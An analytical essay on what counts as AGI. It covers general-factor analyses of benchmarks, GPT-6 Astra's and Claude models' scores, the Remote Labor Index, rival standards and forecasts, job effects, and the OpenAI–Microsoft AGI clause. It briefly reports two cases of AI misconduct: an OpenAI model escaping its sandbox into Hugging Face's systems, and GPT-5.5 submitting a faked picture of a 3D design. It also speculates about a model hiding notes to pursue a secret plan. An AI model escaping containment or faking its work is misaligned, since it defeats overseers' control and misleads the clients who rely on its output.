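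Psychologists disagree about why people's abilities rise together. Some think *g* is a real capacity, such as the efficiency of the brain. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that overlap between tests could produce the same pattern. If the mind had 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test drew on a random half of them, any two tests would share about 25 of their 50, which would give a correlation of 0.5. The first component of ten such tests would explain 55% of the variance in scores, as in people, even though no general ability exists. Another theory is that abilities help each other develop, as reading improves vocabulary.

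Whatever its cause, *g* describes differences among people. An ability that everyone has to the same degree adds nothing to the correlations, however important it is. Yudkowsky therefore thinks *g* is the wrong evidence for anyone who wants to build a general mind. He compares relying on it to studying why some pigeons fly faster than others when the problem is how birds stay in the air at all.

Correlations also don't measure how good anyone is. Suppose five AI systems score 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 in mathematics, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in driving. The correlation is perfect and one factor explains all the variation in the scores, but even the best system drives very badly.

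IQ tests are useful because a person's answers to a few kinds of question predict a good deal about what else that person can do. An adult with an average score can almost certainly hold a conversation and make lunch. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe's program of about 960 lines reached the human average on some of these tests without being able to do either. It could only find the missing letter or number in a series, mostly by checking for standard patterns such as squares or equal steps, and add a beginning or an ending to complete a set of words. For other kinds of question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score that random guessing would earn on average.

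### From blue cars to Go

Yudkowsky thinks of the distance between two domains as the extra work engineers must do before a system that can handle one can handle the other. A system that can drive blue cars needs almost no extra work to drive red ones, and engineers would have to go out of their way to build one that could drive only blue cars. At the other extreme, AlphaGo played Go at a superhuman level without being able to do anything else, though some people had expected that only a general AI could play that well.

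Most of the disagreement is about cases in between. For example, an AI that is a superb engineer might know little about human psychology, or the skills that make it good at engineering might let it learn psychology quickly.

Yudkowsky suspects that people underestimate how much different tasks have in common. An ancient Greek would have seen little resemblance between commanding a ship and working in a smithy, but someone who knows a little about the brain can more easily see that both require planning in stages and correcting movements as they happen. Yudkowsky expects that a better understanding of intelligence would reveal more of these similarities.

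This is a good reason to distrust first impressions, but it is weaker evidence about machines. A person uses the same brain for ships and anvils, but an engineer can use a different method for each, so the distance between two tasks depends partly on how the system is built. Translation and summarising once needed separate programs, and now one language model can do both. Driving still seems further from these tasks, judging by how poorly most general models did on a slow course of traffic cones.

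### One factor in benchmark scores

Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the most models of the recent studies in the table. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider variety of tests, including video, office work and a factory-building game. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers only cybersecurity.

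| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% |

One factor clearly dominates in all four analyses. It is largest where all the tests come from one field and smallest where they are most varied. Thomson's theory of overlap would predict this pattern, but the analyses also differ in their models and methods.

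Part of the factor is progress over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, so analyzing them together raises every correlation, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. The first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. The remaining correlations averaged 0.71, so a model that was good for its time on one test was usually good for its time on the others.

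Earlier work disagreed about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because factors that correlate this much could themselves reflect a more general one, as in the usual picture of human abilities.

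Krakauer also argues that some abilities trade off against others in models. After he removed the first factor, 7 of the 10 correlations between tests were negative, and the average was −0.24. This average is not evidence of a trade-off, because removing the factor would produce about the same average without one. His five tests have nearly equal weights in the first factor, so subtracting it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero. If one is high, the others must be low on average. With *k* tests, this makes the average correlation about −1 ÷ (*k* − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests.

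A more serious limitation is that factor analysis can use only tests on which models differ. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, so there was almost no variation to analyse. The method therefore leaves out abilities that all models lack, which matter most to people who think AGI must match the full range of ordinary human abilities.

Benchmarks also tend to cover what is easy to score, as Newman complained. Haznitrama and colleagues concluded from their own result that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. They then gave ten models versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks. One of the tests was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which item completes a three-by-three pattern. Scores on the picture version, however, had almost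 no correlation with the benchmark average (0.09), although that figure comes from only a few models.

People and models also did worse on different versions of the puzzles. People got about 81% of the picture puzzles right and 43% of the versions made of letters and other characters, while models tended to do better with text. In another test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that are no longer worth opening. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained nothing beyond what the picture already showed. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may process images better. The results still show that two versions of a puzzle can be similarly difficult for a person but differ greatly in difficulty for a machine.

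*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that no single measure of difficulty works for both people and AI, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. A factor that ranks models well against each other may therefore do badly at showing which human abilities they still lack.

### One ability or many separate efforts?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but companies improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

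The difference matters a great deal for the human abilities that models still lack. In a deep world, a company that improves its model's mathematics can expect the model to get somewhat better at planning a child's summer too. In a contingent world, somebody has to collect data on summer planning or build a training exercise for it, and abilities that nobody pays for will stay weak.

Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent view in a second, much smaller factor, which was only borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers and carrying out long tasks, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics than their general level suggested. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

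Developers' accounts also suggest that much of the progress takes deliberate work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's ability at office work partly to "targeted training for professional environments". This doesn't rule out a common ability, because targeted training can have wide effects. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task they weren't trained on and checking whether the results follow the general factor, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. For example, on a test that uses printed music for string quartets, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19. Astra may have become much better at reading images in general, or OpenAI may have trained it on sheet music.

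### GPT-6 Astra's uneven scores

Four of the results that OpenAI published in September 2026 show how much Astra's scores varied from one kind of work to another.

| Test | OpenAI's category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Academic | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer use | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |

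Astra solved almost all of a set of very hard mathematics problems but failed more than half of AutomationBench. All four scores rose from one model to the next, and the lowest rose the most, so the scores became more even.

These percentages do not show where Astra is better or worse than people. Almost no ordinary adult could solve any of the FrontierMath problems, and OpenAI gives no human score for AutomationBench, so 41.4% could be above or below an office worker's score. Equal gains in points also do not mean equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small gain in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse.

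A perfect score can also overstate what a model can do. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen older flaws during training, so it built a new version from flaws no more than three months old. On that version, Astra scored 39%, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% on the original to 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder to exploit, but the drops make it risky to treat a perfect score on a published test as proof of mastery of the whole field.

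### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is better suited to comparing AI with people, because it uses work that people have already done for money. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs collected 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. The fields include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows one project in which a client wants a 3D design of an existing engagement ring with a different centre stone. For each project, an AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its result with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

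The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index. Scores rose quickly after the index appeared.

| System | Result published | Projects completed at professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
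| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The last two figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Better models explain only part of the increase. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client, checking the work and sending it back for changes. The testers also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project and the other models $50, because Fable 5 cost more to run. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, but it would still have scored 14.6% with the other 22 counted as failures.

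The index's standard is far above an ordinary adult's level. Hardly anyone could design a building, animate a video and mix a soundtrack to professional quality, so few people could match 41.3% across all these fields. Like Nilsson's employment test, the index compares one system with a group of specialists, so failing a project doesn't show that a system lacks an ability ordinary people have.

However, the way systems fail can show this. On one 3D project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a model, and the judges could detect the fakery only by opening the model and checking its shape. A client with no design training could at least complain that the picture and the model didn't match. AI judges assessed the work poorly, putting GPT-5.5's success rate at nearly three times the human judges' figure. 新智元 suggests that they were weak at the same things as the agents they were judging, since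 both have to operate professional software and look at the result as a client would. If so, a benchmark that relies on automatic grading could miss this weakness.

The index also gives some evidence that AI abilities don't always rise together. Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, although both models, in the setups adapted to them, did almost perfectly at learning the short games in ARC-AGI-3. The projects that took people longest also weren't reliably the hardest for AI, whereas longer programming tasks usually are harder for it.

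### Are the gaps closing or moving?

Where researchers have kept the same test, there is strong evidence that gaps in AI abilities are closing. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year, across work as different as architecture and audio. Abilities that many people expected to remain difficult for AI, such as using a computer and learning an unfamiliar game, improved along with mathematics. Robotics may be improving too. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics benchmark.

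On the other reading, AI improves at whatever people measure, and people find new gaps as soon as they measure something else. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two had the highest scores on its general index of AI capability. The AGI Society adds that nobody had directly evaluated GPT-6 Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

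The steady appearance of new gaps is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who make benchmarks look for things that models can't do. Epoch AI suspects that a test also gets more attention when the best models do badly on it. Well-known new benchmarks would therefore start with low scores even if very few gaps remained. Rising scores, in turn, can overstate what models are able to do, since developers can train them for any well-known test.

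A fairer method would be to choose the tasks without regard to what AI can do. Researchers could draw 50 jobs at random from a list like Nilsson's, write tests for them, and give the tests once to the best available model and to ordinary adults with comparable training. A year later they could draw another 50 jobs and test the newest model the same way. If abilities rise together, the model should be clearly worse than people at fewer jobs in the second draw, even though no developer could have prepared for those particular jobs. If each ability takes separate work, the gains should be mainly in jobs that companies have already paid to automate.

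## What each standard implies for arrival dates, danger, work and contracts

As long as AI abilities stay uneven, people with different standards will disagree about whether AGI has arrived. They may also disagree about when to worry and which jobs will survive. Until April 2026, the answer to whether AGI had arrived could also have changed how much OpenAI owed Microsoft.

### The announcements of September 2026

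OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing before the launch, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes a firmer remark from him: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

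He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He added that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

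His colleagues gave different answers. About a week earlier, *Time* had quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Around the same time, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that OpenAI was 80% of the way there. These remarks appear in Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI. The 80% figure makes sense only if people agree on what counts as AGI, and Altman himself has called AGI "a very poorly defined" term.

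On 6 September Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of Nvidia's chips (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). He had already said in March that we had achieved AGI (Kahn, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, 2026), citing the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers need, which is a good reason to ask him for evidence but doesn't show that he is wrong.

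Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports the exchange. Marcus was right that nobody can check a claim about AGI without knowing what the speaker means by the term. He pointed to a test he had proposed with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. It has ten very different tasks, and they would accept success on eight as strong evidence that a system is general.

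Forrester, a consulting firm, objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus had already helped Hendrycks and colleagues write a different definition. The complaint is fair, because a critic with several tests to choose from can usually find one that the latest model fails. But Marcus and Brundage's test is lenient in one way, since a system can fail two of the ten tasks and still pass, while a single failure is enough to fail Legg's test.

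Unlike Huang, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to produce something its designers cannot explain. Nobody had tested Astra itself on either of these, so the Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Society states that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", so its comparison shows what Astra can do but does not settle whether it is AGI.

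### What each standard says of the strongest models

Forrester says AGI is here but "just barely competent". In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that can pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. It expected AGI to develop in four stages, and it thinks Astra has reached the first. While playing unfamiliar games, Astra wrote its own programming libraries and learned as it went, but it lost what it had learned when the run ended. Forrester considers collaboration the weakest of the three abilities, because models don't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months.

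Publishing the criteria a year in advance was good practice. But the first stage only requires a system to be effective "within a specific domain" and under close supervision. A narrow program could nearly meet that requirement, so it is a strange first stage for a definition that requires action across domains.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, uses a much higher standard. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he says he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. This is a small version of Legg's search for failures, and Walsh is probably right that it would find some. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney also denies that Astra has achieved AGI, but because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That objection would apply equally to the claim that Astra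 has fallen short.

Two of the people who first promoted the idea of AGI also told Musser that current systems don't qualify. Ben Goertzel finds that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far better than people do from far less reading. His condition is stricter than ARC Prize's, which requires only that a system learn as efficiently as people do.

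The table applies the main standards to the best models of late 2026.

| Standard | Are the best models AGI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary adult's full range, including physical tasks | No | No single model drives or does housework as well as an ordinary adult |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Not shown | Nobody has reported a search of several months that found no failures |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Almost certainly not | Models still have little long-term memory of their own |
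| OpenAI's charter | No | Much paid work is physical, and the best model matched professionals on fewer than half of a set of freelance projects |
| ARC Prize's learning efficiency | No | Models have matched people at learning short games, which are a tiny part of what people can learn |
| Forrester's first stage | Yes, barely | Astra builds tools and learns within a session |
| Chen and colleagues' breadth and depth | Yes | Models perform at expert level in several domains |
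| Agüera y Arcas's open-ended range of tasks | Yes, since the first language models | People can set a model almost any task they can put into words |
| LeCun's rejection of the term | No verdict | He thinks "general" is the wrong word even for people |

Most of these verdicts could stay the same even if everyone agreed on every test result. Huxiu's article argues that the disagreement itself proves AGI has not arrived, because it would end if a system had crossed the threshold. That would follow only if everyone had the same threshold in mind. Agüera y Arcas and Walsh could keep disagreeing for years about a system that keeps improving, until Walsh could find no more gaps in it.

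### Forecasts depend on the standard too

Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after that, The Decoder reports. If minimal AGI came in 2028, full AGI would come between 2031 and 2034. Anyone who quotes one of these dates as "Legg's forecast for AGI" without specifying minimal or full AGI could be wrong by up to six years.

The forecasting site Metaculus has also asked about a weak and a strong version. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the math section of a US college entrance exam, and learn an old video game. The strong version requires a harder Turing test, a programming test, and a large exam on which the system must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject, so a high average can't make up for a very weak subject.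 The system must also assemble a model car, so an AI not connected to a capable robot would fail however well it reasoned. Forecasters have generally expected the strong version to take years longer.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the term "AGI" and talks of "powerful AI", which he compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre. According to Huxiu, he expects it in late 2026 or early 2027. Legg gives minimal AGI even odds of arriving by a later year, although his standard is a typical person, far below a genius. The two forecasts are compatible, because a system could reach genius level in many fields while testers still found ordinary tasks it couldn't do.

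If a standard requires every ability, forecasts also depend on whether the abilities arrive together. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that AI will reach the human level in each of ten abilities by 2030. If the ten arrivals are independent, the chance that all ten happen by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they happen together, it is 90%. Two people could agree on the odds for each ability and still disagree about whether AGI is likely by 2030.

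Financial markets offer another kind of forecast. Roytburg (2026) explains in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, economists would expect real interest rates (rates after inflation) to rise. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. Markets hardly reacted when Huang declared that AGI had arrived.

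This is some evidence that investors don't expect machines to take over most work soon. It has little bearing on Agüera y Arcas's claim, since a system can be general without making anyone much richer. Even under the stock human standard, the market's response would depend on cost. A machine that could do any ordinary job for $1,000 an hour would qualify as AGI, but few employers would use it.

### Danger before full coverage

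A system can be dangerous without matching the full range of human abilities. Brockman told Stratechery that models had gone from "not that useful" to "incredibly capable" in cybersecurity, although none can do everything an ordinary adult can.

In one incident, an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was running it, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Brockman said that the AI had done "very creative things" to get there. It did not need every ability an ordinary person has, such as driving a car, to do this. OpenAI later moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on its own security, and used Astra to look for weaknesses in its systems.

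Gaps in a system's abilities reduce some dangers. It would be hard for a system that forgets everything after each session to carry out a secret plan over several months, unless it could hide notes somewhere. But gaps offer much less protection when a person is using the system to do harm, because that person can supply whatever is missing. If an AI can write excellent attack software but can't open a bank account, the criminal using it can open the account.

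Waiting for full coverage is also risky because the first system to match people at everything would probably exceed them at most things. In the last section's example, where ten abilities reach the human level on independent, random dates within ten years, the last one arrives after about 9.1 years on average. The other nine arrive at dates spread evenly over the time before that, so they have been at or above the human level for about 4.5 years on average. Unless their progress stopped there, they would be far beyond it.

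#### When should the alarm sound?

Critics of a high standard say it delays public concern. If people have learned to worry when AGI arrives, they will be reassured each time they hear that a model is "not AGI", even if it lacks only a physical skill such as folding laundry. Critics of a low standard reply that it makes the term less useful as a warning. If companies repeatedly announce AGI and daily life changes little, people will stop paying attention before a warning matters.

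There are signs that the word "AGI" is losing its usefulness. Altman has called it "an irrelevant marketing term", and Siegler writes that Brockman is treating it as one. OpenAI's 2026 principles give AGI less prominence than its 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Low standards are only partly to blame. Huang gave no standard at all, so his listeners in March could not tell what had changed by September. Chen and colleagues also say that AGI is here, but they explain what they mean, so readers can see that their claim is about expert performance and not about an imminent catastrophe.

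Delay seems the more serious risk, because an overused term is easier to replace than a stolen database is to recover. But that risk is a reason not to tie warnings to AGI, whichever definition people prefer. A warning about hacking should depend on how well a system can hack. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Someone could support that call without agreeing that AGI had arrived.

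OpenAI's charter contains a safety promise that depends on the meaning of "AGI". The company said it would stop competing with and start helping another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Under Agüera y Arcas's definition, this promise stopped applying years ago. If Astra is AGI, as Brockman personally believes, OpenAI may have built it first, in which case no other project can come close to building it "before we do". Under the charter's own definition, AGI hasn't been built yet, so the promise still applies. Competitors therefore can't tell whether it applies without knowing which definition OpenAI would use, and OpenAI's leaders disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

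### Why one missing task can keep a person in the job

A small gap in ability can matter greatly for employment. Suppose every customer requires a worker to do 20 tasks of equal length. An AI system takes over some of them and does them instantly and perfectly, while the worker does the rest.

| Tasks the AI does | Share of the original time the worker still needs | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
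| 10 of 20 | 50% | 2 times as much |
| 15 of 20 | 25% | 4 times |
| 18 of 20 | 10% | 10 times |
| 19 of 20 | 5% | 20 times |
| 20 of 20 | 0% | No worker needed |

With 19 of the 20 tasks automated, output per worker can rise at most twentyfold, because the last task still takes as long as before. Making the AI better at the other 19 would not raise that limit. The worker is needed until the AI can do the twentieth task too. Automating a later task also raises output more than automating an earlier one. Automating the first ten tasks doubles output, and so does automating the nineteenth.

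A firm still needs someone to do the missing task, but it may not need everyone it employs. If the firm has 100 workers and its customers want no more than before, five workers could do all the remaining work. The firm would still need all 100 if the lower cost led customers to buy twenty times as much. The stock human standard marks the point when the last five could go, but many people could lose their jobs long before then.

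Employers can also redesign a job around a task that a machine can't do. They might drop the task, change it into one a machine can do, or have one person do it for many machines, as Waymo does when its remote staff help stuck cars.

#### Checking and reliability

Real systems take time and make mistakes. Suppose the worker has to check each of the 19 automated tasks, and a check takes a tenth as long as doing the task. Each customer then takes the worker as long as 2.9 tasks instead of 1, so output rises about sevenfold instead of twentyfold. If nobody checks and the AI gets each task right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it will get all 19 right for only 38% of customers.

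According to Huxiu's assessment of Astra, AI can complete tasks of up to 12 hours alone if a 50% success rate is enough, but only up to 70 minutes if the required rate is 80%. Employers would usually want a rate well above 80%, so a model that sometimes finishes a long project may still need supervision through most of a working day.

Checking can take people much less time where a machine can do it, though few jobs are as easy to verify as chip design. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI used its own model to help design a chip, and that a month before a deadline the engineers had to choose between reading the model's changes and letting it make more. They let it make more because they had designed the system so that software could verify the changes. When the engineers read the changes later, they found many improvements that were already on their own list but that they would never have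 had time to make.

Running a shop is an example of work that is hard to verify. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI managed on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI may well have handled most of a shopkeeper's tasks competently, but a few bad decisions about money and staff were enough to make the shop unprofitable.

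#### What has happened to jobs so far

Early evidence on employment fits this picture fairly well. According to Huxiu, a European Central Bank survey found that companies that use AI heavily were more likely than others to be adding staff. But employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. One explanation is that beginners tend to do the routine tasks that AI takes over first, while experienced workers do the tasks that remain. But fast-growing companies may also be keener to buy AI, and employers may have cut junior hiring for unrelated reasons.

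Goertzel's experience with Astra also resembles the middle rows of the table. He gets more done because Astra speeds up work he could already do, but he still has to supply the creative part. Brockman says software engineers are working harder than ever now that AI writes code, because they feel they are wasting time whenever their agents are idle.

In some jobs, people may choose to keep the last task even though AI could do it. Brockman thinks people should remain accountable for what their companies do, however capable AI becomes. For the same reason, a hospital might want a doctor to sign off on every treatment, even if the doctor almost never changed anything. A system could then fully meet the stock human standard and the job would still exist.

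### OpenAI's definition and its agreement with Microsoft

OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", so a system that can't drive could still qualify. The charter is stricter than the usual human standard in another respect, because that standard only requires a system to match people.

The definition leaves open how to measure "most", and counting jobs, hours or wages could give different answers. Rebecca Johnson adds that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and "what societies choose to reward". She also asks why economic value should define general intelligence.

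Automation could also change whether an AI counts as AGI. Suppose an AI outperforms people at work worth $51 of every $100 in the economy, so it just qualifies. Competition between AI companies then cuts the price of that work by 90%, to about $5, while the other $49 stays the same. The AI now outperforms people at only about 9% of the work by value. It would no longer qualify, although it could still do everything it did before.

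#### How the clause worked

These uncertainties became a commercial problem because Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. When the two companies became partners in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) describes the resulting clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's founders thought AGI would be too important for any one company to own, so Microsoft could profit from earlier technology but not from AGI itself.

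A later agreement reportedly defined AGI by profit. According to documents The Information described in 2024, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

Profit is much easier to measure than general intelligence, but the two have little to do with each other. A narrow program that traded shares extremely well could pass a profit test, while a general system might fail it if competitors sold something similar at cost.

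OpenAI (2025) announced the first detailed public terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and several important terms still depended on the panel's decision. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced another agreement, which replaced those conditions with dates.

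| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers | Only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
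| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |

Under the October terms, OpenAI stood to gain from a low standard for AGI and Microsoft from a high one. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*, and those payments would have ended once the panel verified AGI. OpenAI could not decide the matter alone, but the public announcement did not say what test the panel would apply. If the panel had used Agüera y Arcas's standard, it could have verified AGI at once. Under the stock human standard, Microsoft could have objected for as long as it could find an ordinary task that OpenAI's models failed.

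#### Has the clause gone?

The April announcement never mentions AGI, but it says the payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal.

The best confirmation that the clause has gone came in September, when a reporter asked Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He answered that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in the account that Siegler quotes. The contract is not public, but his statement and the fixed dates leave little reason to doubt that the clause was removed. Its removal also meant that he could say AGI had arrived without affecting what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

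With fixed dates, the clause no longer serves its original purpose. If OpenAI builds something in 2029 that everyone agrees is AGI, Microsoft will still have a licence to it for three more years, though no longer an exclusive one. But both companies know how long the licence will last without having to agree on what counts as AGI.

The October agreement also contained a measurable substitute for AGI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI on its own, but until OpenAI declared AGI, any models Microsoft built that way would be subject to thresholds on computing power. Computing power is a crude guide to what a model can do, but two companies can measure it and get the same number. A city that hires a driverless bus service can similarly specify in the contract which roads the buses must cover, whether those include construction zones, and how often a person may step in to help.
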